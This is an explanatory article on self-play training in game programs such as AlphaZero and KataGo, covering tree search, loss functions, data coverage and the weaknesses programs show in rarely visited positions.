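# Self-play and self-generated training data in game-playing AI, and how reliable the learned behaviour is

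## How a program learns a game by playing itself

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against current or past copies of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trying actions and receiving a score, without being given the right answers. Arthur Samuel used it to train a draughts program in the 1950s. Since 2017, programs trained this way have learned to play Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) well beyond human level, starting with only the rules.

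A program that learns by playing itself produces its own training data, so its current way of playing determines which positions it learns about. The resulting programs are strong, but it is much less clear how reliable they are in positions that their own games rarely or never reached. Some researchers think self-play finds and removes a program's weaknesses, because a copy of the program can win by exploiting them, while others think it leaves some weaknesses in place.

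### One chess position

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, uses a policy, a value estimate and a tree search. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) illustrates them with a position from a game in which AlphaZero played White against Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish has just moved its queen to f8, and White has to choose its thirtieth move. The candidates include pawn moves to c6 and d5.

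AlphaZero's neural network takes a position as input and gives two outputs. The first is the network's policy, which gives a probability for every legal move. In general, a policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that an agent uses to choose its next move in a given situation. The second is the value estimate, a prediction of the game's result on a scale where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

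AlphaZero looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search before it chooses a move, rather than immediately playing the most probable one. The search builds a tree of possible continuations with the current position at its root. Each simulation starts at the root and follows moves until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds it to the tree. The program then adds one visit to every move on the path and updates each move's average value. The number of visits measures how much the program looks ahead per move.

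At each step down the tree, the simulation follows the move *a* with the highest score on this formula:

$$\text{score}(a)=Q(a)+c_{\text{explore}}\;P(a)\;\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{N(a)+1}$$

Here *Q* is the average value of the positions the search has reached so far through the move, *P* is the probability the network gave the move, *N*(*a*) is the number of visits to the move, *N*<sub>total</sub> is the number of visits to all the moves in that position, and *c*<sub>explore</sub> is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The search may visit a move because it has worked well so far, or because the network gave it a high probability and it still has few visits.

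As an invented example, suppose the network gives c6 a probability of 0.5 and d5 a probability of 0.1. After 100 visits, the search has tried c6 60 times, with an average value of 0.10 for White, and d5 five times, with an average of 0.30. The other moves share the remaining 35 visits and average 0. With the constant set to 1, c6 scores 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/61, or about 0.18, and d5 scores 0.30 + 0.1 × 10/6, or about 0.47, so the next simulation goes to d5. If the averages hold, nearly all later simulations do too, and after 800 visits d5 has more than four-fifths of the total. In the real game, AlphaZero's search also examined c6, and the program then played d5.

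### The training loop

Training starts from a network with random weights, which plays at random. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the procedure and its settings:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a search of 800 simulations, then draws a move at random in proportion to the visit counts. The same network serves both sides. A little random noise in the probabilities at the root gives unlikely moves a chance of a visit.
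2. For every position in the game, the program stores the share of visits that each move received, written **π**. When the game is over it adds the final result *z*, as seen by the player whose turn it was.
3. Training draws batches of 4,096 stored positions and adjusts the network's weights, so that its move probabilities **p** come closer to **π** and its value estimate *v* comes closer to *z*.
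4. The program plays its next games with the updated network.

OpenSpiel's *AlphaZero*, the documentation of an open-source re-implementation, describes a training loop in which the search uses the network's outputs to generate training data for that same network.

AlphaZero uses each updated network immediately to generate new training games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a stricter rule for its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which learned only Go. A new network had to win more than 55% of 400 test games against the best network so far before it could generate any training data. AlphaGo Zero also trained only on the latest 500,000 games, so games played by earlier, weaker networks gradually dropped out of the data.

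A loss function measures how far the network is from its targets, and training consists of making it smaller. AlphaZero's has three terms:

$$l = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared difference between the result and the prediction. If the network gave White a value of 0.2 and White lost, the term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44; if White had won, it would be 0.64. The second term compares the search's visit shares with the network's probabilities. It is large when the search gave many visits to a move to which the network gave a low probability, and smallest when the two agree. In the invented example, where d5 received 85% of the visits, that move alone contributes about 1.96 when the network gives it a probability of 0.1, and about 0.14 when the probability has risen to 0.85. The third term is a small constant times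 the sum of the squares of the network's weights, θ. It keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise chance patterns in the data.

The target *z* records how one game ended between two copies of the current program, so the value estimate reflects what tends to happen when the program plays itself, which may differ from what would happen under perfect play. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, points out that this signal is also sparse, because a whole game yields a single noisy win or loss, while the search yields a target for the policy at every move. Wu's Go program KataGo therefore searches thoroughly on only a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest, which gives more finished games for the same computation. It also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board. Unlike a loss alone, these extra targets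 give a hint of where on the board the network went wrong.

### Why the targets are better than the network's own estimates

If **π** just repeated **p**, training would not improve the network. The search adds information because its simulations evaluate positions several moves ahead, where the consequences of a move are easier to see. A simulation that reaches the end of a game is scored by the rules rather than by the network's estimate.

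Averaging the network's value estimates also helps. Silver and colleagues argue that errors in these estimates tend to cancel when the search averages over a large part of the tree. Alpha-beta search, the traditional method in chess, works back from the best reply at every step and so carries the biggest error up to the root. Errors cancel only if some estimates are too high and others too low, so if a network overrates a whole family of related positions, the average over that family is also too high.

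Search makes the program much stronger. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues rated the finished network on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The network was rated 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move without search, a little below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. With search, it was rated 5,185.

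Training moves the network's estimates towards the search's results, so the next search starts from better estimates and improves on them again. This is a version of policy iteration, an algorithm that alternates between estimating how good the current policy is and improving it. The program trains the network only on positions that come up in its games, so the network has to generalise to all others.

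The opponent's strength also matters. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game, so they can't tell from the results which moves were better than others. In self-play the two sides are equally strong by design, and they improve at the same rate. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), found self-play especially good early in learning. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a similar benefit throughout training, as each round makes the program slightly stronger and the next round's games therefore become better training material.

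Self-play can work even from a random start. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) reports that his networks learned elementary backgammon tactics, such as hitting the opponent's exposed pieces and playing safe, within a few thousand games. He had thought this unlikely at first, because two random players can take hundreds or thousands of moves to finish a game that takes humans 50 or 60. AlphaGo Zero went through similar stages. After three hours it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner, and by 19 hours it handled territory and the life and death of groups. But it came to understand ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn almost at once, only much later in training. A drawback of self-play is that an equal opponent shares the learner's blind spots, so the learner isn't penalised for mistakes that neither copy knows how to punish.

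### From draughts to KataGo

Samuel's draughts program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in pieces. In one version of the method, two copies of the program played each other. One adjusted its weights after every move, while the other kept its weights fixed and took over the new ones whenever it lost. After eight or ten hours of machine time, the program could outplay Samuel. Three decades later, TD-Gammon replaced the hand-made sum with a neural network. After each move it shifted its estimate for the current position towards its estimate for the next one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. After 200,000 games with only the raw board as input, it played as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program by Tesauro that had learned from expert games using hand-made features. According to the abstract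 of *Temporal Difference Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, an earlier report on this work, the self-taught networks surpassed comparable ones trained on a massive set of expert data. Later versions of TD-Gammon also used Neurogammon's hand-made features, so they relied partly on human knowledge. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

Computers took longer to beat top players at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, a result that experts had expected to be at least ten years away, according to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020). AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict expert moves from human games, then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. After three days of training, it beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained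 for 40 days, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but had started from human data. AlphaZero then applied the method to chess and shogi. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, it won 155 and lost 6. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion. Wu reports that KataGo later surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. KataGo's code and trained networks are public, unlike AlphaZero's, so outsiders can examine them directly.

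| Program | Self-play games | Visits per move in training | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 1,600 | about 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 1,600 | about 40 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 800 | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 800 | 12 hours |
| KataGo | 4.2 million | 600 to 1,000 on a quarter of moves, 100 to 200 on the rest | 19 days |

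The training times differ mostly because of hardware. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, whereas KataGo used at most 28 graphics processors.

### Strength on average and strength at worst

Self-play is attractive because it needs no human data and the program can always generate more training data by playing another game. Records of human games can be expensive or missing, and they may limit what a program can learn from them. To test this, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict expert moves. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. A self-play program has to simulate the result of every move and score every finished game, so the method requires exact knowledge of the rules, which is easy to provide for board games.

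Self-play can supply endless data that still covers only a narrow range of situations. The training distribution is the set of situations that occur in training, each weighted by how often it occurs. A situation that occurs rarely or never in training is off-distribution. In a mild example from shogi, AlphaZero's training games often included one of the two most common human openings but rarely the other, from which AlphaZero departed on the first move.

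This matters because there are two ways of asking how good an agent is. Average-case performance is how well it does in typical play, and worst-case performance is how badly an opponent can make it do. If *u*(*A*, *B*) is the expected score of agent *A* against opponent *B*, and *w*<sub>B</sub> is how often *A* normally meets that opponent, then

$$\text{average} = \sum_B w_B\,u(A,B), \qquad \text{worst} = \min_B u(A,B).$$

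An agent's average performance can be much better than its worst-case performance. Suppose an agent wins 999 games in 1,000 against its usual opponents, but always misjudges a position that can be reached by one legal line of play. Its average is close to perfect, but an opponent who knows the line and can force it wins every time. Superhuman Go programs have lost to weak opponents in much this way. Game theorists measure the worst case by a quantity called exploitability.

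Match scores and Elo ratings, including all those above, are averages over particular opponents. To test AlphaZero more broadly, Silver and colleagues started extra matches from the most popular human chess openings. AlphaZero beat Stockfish from every one, and they concluded that it had mastered a wide spectrum of chess. But AlphaZero had played those openings frequently in training, so the matches mostly tested it on familiar positions. A further match used the set openings of the 2016 engine championship, many of them lopsided. Both programs lost more games there, but AlphaZero still won convincingly, which is somewhat better evidence of broad skill. But in all these matches, the opponent was a program built to play good chess in general, and nobody had trained it to look for positions that AlphaZero would get wrong.

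## Why the training data have no fixed target

In supervised learning, the most common way to train a neural network, the data exist before training starts. To build a program that reads handwritten digits, researchers collect images, label each one with the right digit, and adjust the weights θ of a network *f* until its average error is small:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

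Here *x* is an image, *y* its label, ℓ the size of the error, and *D* the distribution that the images and labels come from. *D* does not depend on what the network does. If the network misreads sevens, the data still contain as many sevens as before, so training keeps penalising the mistake. Researchers can also hold back some images and test the finished network on them, which gives a fair estimate of its accuracy on further images from the same source. The Go network that learned to predict expert moves also had a fixed *D*, made up of human games, but AlphaGo Zero did not.

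### What changes from one round to the next

Let π be the policy that a program uses to generate its games, which in AlphaZero means the network and the search together. The state-visitation distribution of π gives each position *s* its share of all the positions in those games:

$$d_\pi(s)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{number of times } s \text{ occurs in a game}]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{number of positions in a game}]}$$

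In one round of self-play, the training data come from games in which both players use the policy π. The probability that a game follows a particular line of moves is therefore the product of the probabilities that π gives to each move, ∏ π(*a*<sub>i</sub> | *s*<sub>i</sub>). If the program halves the probability of one move, it also halves the frequency of every position that games reach only through that move.

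Programs of this type train on a store of games from several recent rounds. If the store holds games by the last *m* policies, and a share *w*<sub>j</sub> of its positions comes from policy π<sub>j</sub>, the loss in round *k* is

$$L_k(\theta)=\sum_{j=k-m+1}^{k} w_j\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_j}}\Big[(z_j-v_\theta(s))^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}_j(s)^{\top}\log \mathbf{p}_\theta(s)\Big]$$

where *z*<sub>j</sub> is the result of the game that π<sub>j</sub> played through *s*, **π**<sub>j</sub>(*s*) is the share of visits that its search gave each move, and *v* and **p** are the outputs of the network in training. (The formula omits the small penalty on large weights.) Old rounds drop out of the sum as new ones enter. Wu reports that KataGo's store grew to about 22 million positions by the end of a run that generated 241 million, so roughly nine-tenths of the data had gone by then.

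The positions in the training data change because the program plays different games once it starts choosing different moves. AlphaGo Zero's games in its third hour, when it captured stones greedily, must have looked very different from its games on the third day.

In self-play, the opponent changes as the program learns, because the opponent is the same program. Suppose Black sets a trap that wins if White overlooks it and loses otherwise, with a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1. If White overlooks the trap in eight games out of ten, Black's average result is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Once White has learned the answer and overlooks it in only one game out of ten, the average falls to 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, although the position is the same.

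The training targets change too. The visit shares depend on the current network, because it guides the search, and the result depends on how the current program plays the rest of the game.

Even a finished program doesn't have one obvious target for its value estimate. In the forum thread *Opening study with KataGo* (2021), Wu imagines two equally strong programs. One sometimes varies its moves at random, while the other always plays the same move in a given position but learned from games with varied openings. Both might give Black a 90% chance in some position. If each program then plays that position out against itself many times, Black wins some percentage of the first program's games, but either all or none of the second's. Wu concludes that measuring the error of a win rate first requires asking "error relative to what?", and that this question has no unique answer.

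Training can still work well under these conditions. According to Plaat, AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating rose smoothly, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier researchers had reported. Plaat calls self-play "reinforcement learning squared", because both the search and the network learn from the program's own results, and credits the stability to small training steps, a very large number of games and plenty of exploration. But Elo ratings measure average strength, so the smooth rise doesn't show whether play in rare positions also improved.

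### How a misjudged move disappears from the data

If a program tries a certain move in one game in 1,000, a million games contain about 1,000 samples of what happens after it. A single result of +1 or −1 is noisy, but the average of 1,000 results has a standard error of about 0.03, which is small enough to tell a good move from a bad one.

Suppose the program misjudges the move early in training, when its network is still crude, and starts playing it in only one game in a million. The next million games will contain about one sample of the move. Only that game's result can correct the misjudgement, and it may be misleading because the program has little experience of playing such positions. A store of 500,000 games, like AlphaGo Zero's, would hold half a sample on average.

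In self-play, unlike in a fixed dataset, a program's error can remove the training examples that would correct it. This happens when the program underrates a move, because it stops playing the move and collects no further evidence about it. An overrated move is played often and loses, which produces evidence against it. Underrating a move can also make the program misjudge earlier moves. If both copies of the program underrate a strong reply, neither plays it, and the move that allows the reply looks safer than it is.

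The example treats each move as if the program learned about it separately, which makes the problem look worse than it often is. A network generalises, so good results from similar moves in other positions can raise its estimate of a neglected move. This helps least when the data contain few moves similar to the neglected one.

### Exploration noise and its limits

The standard remedy is to make the program explore, which is the purpose of the random noise at the root of each search. In KataGo, the noise has a weight of one quarter:

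$$P(a)=0.75\,P_{\text{network}}(a)+0.25\,\eta(a)$$

The noise η is a random set of probabilities that add up to one. In Go, most of the total usually falls on a handful of moves, so in any one search a few unlikely moves have a real chance of being explored.

That chance may still be too small. Suppose the noise raises the probability of a neglected move to 0.05. By the end of an 800-visit search with the exploration constant set to 1, the exploration term for an unvisited move is 0.05 × √800, or about 1.4, so the search will have tried it. That first visit halves the term to 0.7. If the network rates the resulting position at −0.6, the move scores −0.6 + 0.7 = 0.1, and the search doesn't return to it if the best move averages 0.2. Wu saw in informal tests that a good move could get a bad first evaluation and remain undiscovered. KataGo therefore gives every root move that has received a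 visit at least √(2*PN*) visits, where *P* is the move's probability and *N* is the total number of visits so far. The move in the example would get about nine, enough to look a little further ahead. Most moves promoted by noise are bad, so KataGo then subtracts the extra visits from the training target unless the move turned out well.

Noise in the search affects the data only if the program also plays some of the unusual moves. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) explains why it does so mainly near the start of a game. In the version of AlphaZero described there, the program chooses each of the first *k* moves at random, in proportion to how often the search visited them, and afterwards always plays the most visited move. Random moves give the network more varied positions to learn from, but they also weaken play, so the results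 come from a weaker player than the designers want. More noise later in the game would improve coverage (how many of the possible situations the training data include, and how often) but make the value targets worse.

Noise also acts on one move at a time. If a plan needs five unusual moves and the program plays each of them 1% of the time, the whole plan occurs on average once in ten billion games. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess. The odds are better if the plan starts to look promising halfway through, because the search can then find the remaining moves without noise.

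A more direct approach is to change where games begin. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) points out that standard AlphaZero starts every game from the empty board, so it reaches late positions only through its own earlier moves. Trudeau and Bowling instead start some games from an archive of earlier positions, and their program learned faster than standard AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9×9 Go. But the archive can hold several copies of the same position, so a random draw is still more likely to pick positions that the program often reaches or considers.

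### The rules as a fixed anchor

One could object that this overstates the problem, because the rules of Go are fixed. They determine who has won a finished game, and therefore the value of every earlier position under perfect play, whatever the program currently estimates. Each training game ends in a result scored by these rules rather than by the program, and over millions of games those results should pull its estimates towards the true values.

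The rules of a game determine the right answer in each position, but not how much each position counts in training. In a small game, a program could store a separate estimate for each position, and some learning methods provably reach the correct values as long as the program keeps visiting every position. How often it visits each one then affects only the speed of learning. But a network uses the same weights for all positions, so a change that improves its estimate for one may worsen its estimate for another. Training resolves this conflict in favour of the positions that occur more often.

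In a comment on the online post *Go has been un-solved*, Wu writes that large ring-shaped groups of stones whose survival is in doubt probably arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Wu suspects that KataGo's network learned a simple way of counting a group's free neighbouring points that fails on rings but works everywhere else. Once a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games started with such groups on the board, many of the network's predictions about them shifted dramatically within two months, even though the rules, and so the right answers, had not changed.

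Some of the weighting is deliberate. KataGo gives much less weight in training to positions from games that are already decided. It plays these games to the end, but once its search has given one side less than a 5% chance of winning for five turns in a row, it keeps as few as a tenth of the positions that follow.

### A test on two solved games

Nobody can say exactly how far the results of self-play in Go depart from the right answers, because nobody knows perfect play on a full board. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) used two games small enough for a computer to solve, Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and try to line up four. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it together with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned top-left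 square loses.

In Chomp, the player to move is losing exactly when the position's Grundy number is 0, so perfect play means always leaving the opponent a 0. A position's Grundy number is the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that is not the Grundy number of any position one move away. When only the poisoned square is left, the number is 0. With one more square beside it, the player can move to that 0, so the number is 1. A row of three squares can be reduced to either of these positions, so its number is 2.

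Kong and colleagues trained an AlphaZero-style program on each game, with three runs per setting. They trained a second version using an exact solver, which supplied the best moves for positions from the program's own games. The loss for this version was lower when the network gave those moves high probability. The search and the value targets stayed the same. After training, each version played 60 games against itself, and the solver checked every move made from a position where a best move existed. The researchers also tested the programs on positions they had generated with random legal moves.

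| Game | Training | Best moves in its own games | Best moves in random positions | Lost positions that the same player later won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play | 78.5% | 33 of 56 | 117 of 814 |
| Connect Four | Self-play with exact moves | 84.9% | 43 of 56 | 150 of 863 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Self-play | 60.9% | 17 of 34 | 15 of 487 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Self-play with exact moves | 94.8% | 34 of 34 | 149 of 1,065 |
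| Chomp, 10×11 | Self-play | 47.4% | 14 of 35 | 21 of 484 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Self-play with exact moves | 100% | 29 of 35 | 0 of 793 |

With self-play alone, all 180 games contained at least one mistake. The first mistake usually came on the first or second move in Connect Four and always on the first move in Chomp. Play in Chomp became consistently correct only late in the game, when few squares remained. This fits the idea that the rules constrain the training data most near the end of a game, since the result of an early position depends on many more of the program's own moves.

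In Connect Four, about 14% of theoretically lost positions ended in a win for the player who should have lost (last column), because the other copy failed to take advantage. In training, such a position gets the label +1 when perfect play would give −1. Kong and colleagues call this a moving-target problem, in which the network has to fit targets that its own changing estimates produced, and an early mistake can distort the data that follow.

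The column doesn't show that bad labels caused the weak play. With help from the solver, the share of mislabelled positions rose in Connect Four and rose from 3% to 14% on the 9×10 Chomp board, yet the moves got better. Mislabelled positions were also a minority, so an average over many games could still move training in the right direction. The labels accurately recorded what happened when these two copies played each other, and were wrong only by the standard of perfect play.

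Longer training might have removed many of the errors, since the Chomp programs trained on only 7,000 games per run and the Connect Four programs on 14,000. The Connect Four solver also counts a slower win as a mistake when a faster one exists, so the programs' play looks worse than their results. On square Chomp boards, where the first player can win by copying the opponent's moves across the diagonal, the standard program always chose the right winning move in the published sample games. Kong and colleagues warn against generalising beyond these two games. *Analysing KataGo (2024)* describes more encouraging work by Haque and colleagues, who compared Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program derived from AlphaZero, with perfect play in chess endgames. They found that more training and deeper search were very effective at increasing the number of optimal moves.

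### Off-distribution relative to what?

In self-play, whether a situation is off-distribution depends on which part of training it is compared with. The clumsy fights from a program's first hours of training may make up a noticeable share of all the games it played, but be absent from the data it last trained on. They are then on-distribution for the whole run but off-distribution for the final network, which may have lost the ability to handle them.

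Reliability needs a yardstick that doesn't move with the program. A reference distribution is a fixed, weighted set of situations in which the agent is meant to perform well and against which researchers could test it. If ρ(*s*) is the weight of a position in the reference distribution and *e*(*s*) is the program's error there, then its error on the reference distribution is

$$\sum_s \rho(s)\,e(s)=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\frac{\rho(s)}{d_\pi(s)}\,e(s)$$

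for positions that occur in training at all. The ratio shows how badly the training average can mislead. If some type of position makes up 1% of the reference distribution but one in a million training positions, the ratio is 10,000. An error of size 1 there adds 0.01 to the error that matters and only 0.000001 to the one that training reduces.

One of several candidates for ρ weights **all legal positions** equally. Go has about 2 × 10<sup>170</sup> of them, and nearly all are scatterings of stones that no sensible game would produce, so a program could misjudge most of them and never lose a game because of it. The random positions in the study by Kong and colleagues are a less extreme case because they come from random play, which reaches some positions more often than others. The programs did worse on them than in their own games in five of the six rows of the table, but each row has only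 34 to 56 positions, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

**Positions under perfect play** are a better candidate for the target. A player who never makes a mistake doesn't need to know how to recover from one, but does need an answer to every move by the opponent, so the set has to include positions after an opponent's errors. The Chomp program with solver help on the 10×11 board played 60 perfect games against itself and still chose wrongly in six of the 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that it became brittle in positions that perfect play may never reach. That would be harmless for a program that always played perfectly from the start, but not for one that took over a game from somebody else. For full-size Go, nobody can specify the set of positions that perfect play requires.

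Researchers have large, fixed collections of human games, but they still have to choose which players to include, because beginners and professionals reach different positions. New games also change as people copy the programs. Plaat mentions that books have appeared on the Go theory that came out of AlphaGo's play. More importantly, past games are a poor guide to what an opponent with a new plan will do. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* describes positions that rarely occur in human games but that an opponent can reliably create. A program could do very well on a test made from human games and still lose to that opponent.

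Users care about **the situations met in use**, which depend on what the program is for. Many people use KataGo to analyse amateur games, so Wu adjusted its training for this. In 5% of games, Black gets extra free moves at the start. In another 5%, the program departs from normal play early on by picking the best of three to ten random moves. In 2.5% of positions, it tries an alternative move and searches for the right response. Wu thought these measures did little for KataGo's strength. Their purpose was to give it experience of positions in which both sides had played badly, which strong self-play would never normally produce.

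People also use Go programs to study composed problems. *Updates and a New Run*, a blog post from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu developed KataGo, discusses problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, an eighteenth-century Japanese collection. As far as the developers knew, the problem's highly unusual shapes had caused every earlier program, including a version of KataGo from that June, to fail almost completely at analysing it.

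For most purposes, the right standard is how the program does on the positions it meets in use, but this standard is the hardest to specify in advance. Those positions depend on the mix of opponents, and opponents can learn. If they find a position that the program misjudges, they will steer towards it, and a position that used to be very rare may turn up in every game.

### From self-play strength to reliability

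The case against treating self-play strength as a measure of reliability can now be set out in steps:

1. A trained network is dependable mainly on inputs like those it trained on.
2. In self-play, the agent's own policy selects those inputs.
3. That selection need not match the situations that the agent meets in use.
4. Therefore, strength in self-play does not measure reliability in use.

A program with an excellent self-play record may be reliable, but we can't establish that from its record. To pass testing, for example, a new KataGo network has to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one. The two networks learned from much the same data, so a weakness they share may never affect the result.

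The first premise includes the word "mainly" because some of what networks learn carries over to unfamiliar positions. Otherwise they would be useless in Go, where most games soon reach a position that has never occurred before. How well this learning carries over depends on whether the new position resembles the old ones in the features that the network uses, which is hard to tell from the outside. Search can also make up for a poor first estimate if it looks far enough ahead to reach positions that the network judges correctly.

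Designers can make the training data depend less on the program's own play by adding noise, unusual openings or chosen starting positions. But they are then selecting part of the data themselves, so they have to know or guess which situations the program is missing.

People who trust self-play have most reason to dispute the third premise, but their objection depends on the copy finding that a position is worth reaching. They argue that if a copy can win by exploiting a weakness, self-play should lead to the positions where the program is weak, and the training data should come to include whatever a dangerous opponent would try. But if the program wrongly evaluates such a position as good for the side that is actually losing, so does its copy, which will avoid the attack for the same reason that the program fails to defend against it.

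## Which positions self-play visits, and what happens in the rest

A self-play program can misjudge a position for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Its training games may never have reached anything like the position. The position may resemble familiar ones, but what the network learned from them may not carry over. Or the right answer may depend on a rule that the network can't learn from game results, however many games it plays.

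If a training run contains *n*(*s*) copies of position *s*, and ρ is a reference distribution, one way to measure its coverage is

$$C_m=\sum_{s:\,n(s)\ge m}\rho(s)$$

Coverage is the weighted share of the positions that matter that training visited at least *m* times. Generalisation is how well the network does on positions that training didn't visit. Representability is whether the network can learn the rule at all. Training may never find a setting of the network's weights that gives the right answers even if one exists, but the result for the user is the same as if none existed.

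An experimenter can tell these causes apart by adding the missing positions to the training data. If the errors disappear, the network could learn those positions but had trained on too few of them. If the errors disappear in the added positions but remain in similar ones, the network generalises poorly. If errors persist even in positions that appear often in training, better coverage won't remove them.

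### Every position in noughts and crosses

Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand legal positions, so a researcher can compare a program's value estimate with the correct value in every one. Grupen (2023) did this for AlphaZero in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*. With search, the program soon learned to draw against a perfect opponent, the best possible result. When Grupen switched off the search and let the policy network choose the moves, the program played much worse.

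The value estimates also had faults that the results didn't reveal. Grupen measured the squared error, which reaches its maximum of 4 when the network predicts a certain loss in a won position. One cluster of errors lay above 1 and another above 3.5, so some of the network's predictions were confident but wrong. The error was highest in positions that came up rarely or never in training.

Rare positions might be harder, so this pattern alone doesn't show that a lack of visits caused the errors. But Grupen trained another version that started each game from a random legal position. Errors above 3 almost vanished in this version, whereas standard AlphaZero made them in about 4% of positions. The same kind of network could therefore learn the right values once it had trained on those positions, which makes poor coverage the likely cause of the worst errors. Random starts did not make the policy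 and value estimates agree any better, though. In many positions, standard AlphaZero's policy picked a winning move while its value estimate predicted a loss, and the random-start version had as much disagreement.

The errors didn't hurt AlphaZero's match results, because noughts and crosses is short enough for the search to make up for them. To look for similar errors in larger games, Grupen made trained programs play 100,000 games against themselves, always choosing the move that their search rated worst. This produced more than 10,000 endgame positions with a squared error above 1 in noughts and crosses on a 4×4 board, and more than 50,000 in Connect Four. Both sides reached these positions by playing badly on purpose, so the counts don't show whether an opponent who wants to win could get there.

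### How far into a game self-play explores

Researchers can't check every position in larger games, but they can count the ones that training visits. Trudeau and Bowling counted the different unfinished positions that AlphaZero visited after each number of moves. In Connect Four, the curve of these counts bends sharply at the tenth move, where the program stopped drawing its moves at random. The count then gradually falls, partly because more games have ended. In 9×9 Go, where games rarely end early, the count stays fairly level.

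Even if self-play visits the same number of positions at each depth, its coverage shrinks with depth because the number of possible positions grows so fast. On a 9×9 board, there are 6,480 possible positions after two moves and about 470 trillion after ten, ignoring captures. Most of them are of no interest, but the number of interesting ones grows too.

Trudeau and Bowling made the same count for Go-Exploit, their version of AlphaZero that starts some games from an archive of earlier positions. Go-Exploit visited more distinct positions in total, with the largest gain late in the game. It visited fewer near the beginning because fewer of its games started there. With a fixed budget, improving coverage of one part of the game usually reduces coverage of another.

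### A Go problem from 1713

Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron* tests how well self-play covers the positions in Go, a game far too large to check exhaustively. Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, then the strongest recognised player in Japan, compiled the collection in 1713. The problem's main line contains a strange formation called a hanezeki, and some early choices affect the result as much as 100 moves later. Players have written books about the problem without settling its solution, and earlier programs almost completely failed to analyse it.

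KataGo's developers wanted to know whether a program could master the problem if self-play concentrated on it. According to Jane Street, they trained the strongest network from KataGo's 19-day run for another week on the same 28 graphics processors. About 70% of the new games started from the problem, and the other 30% were ordinary games to keep the network good at normal play.

About a sixth of the games on the problem started from its opening position. The rest started from later positions, taken from human attempts at a solution or from lines that KataGo had preferred early in the week. Variations multiply with every move, so a plain random draw would have picked almost nothing but positions near the end. The developers therefore made each stage about equally likely. They never told KataGo how humans had judged any position. They adjusted the komi, the points that White receives for moving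 second, to make each starting position roughly even by KataGo's own estimate. A single point could then decide the game, which forced the program to play precisely.

During the week, KataGo's preferred line kept switching between known variations. It found the "guzumi", one of the strangest moves in the human solution, only in the last few days. By the end, it had confirmed most of the surprising tactics that people had found and pointed out apparent mistakes in some of their side variations. It also proposed three new moves along the main line. Black won by 3 points in the best line previously known, but KataGo estimated that White would win by 1 or 2 with the new moves.

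KataGo's network could therefore learn these shapes, despite its earlier failure. Its design stayed the same, and a week of practice made it the first program with a good understanding of the problem. But people chose starting positions for that practice, many of them from human analysis. Nobody ran the experiment from the opening position alone, so we don't know whether KataGo would have found the key ideas without this help.

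The evidence of success is also informal. The developers judged KataGo's understanding from its preferred lines, and there is no proven solution to compare them with. In a few lines its estimates were still far off, and in others it needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the move that seemed right. The project also covered only one problem, already known to be difficult for programs. Jane Street leaves open whether there is a less demanding way to prepare a program for composed problems, or a general remedy for the weaknesses this problem exposed.

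### Practice on one puzzle and success on another

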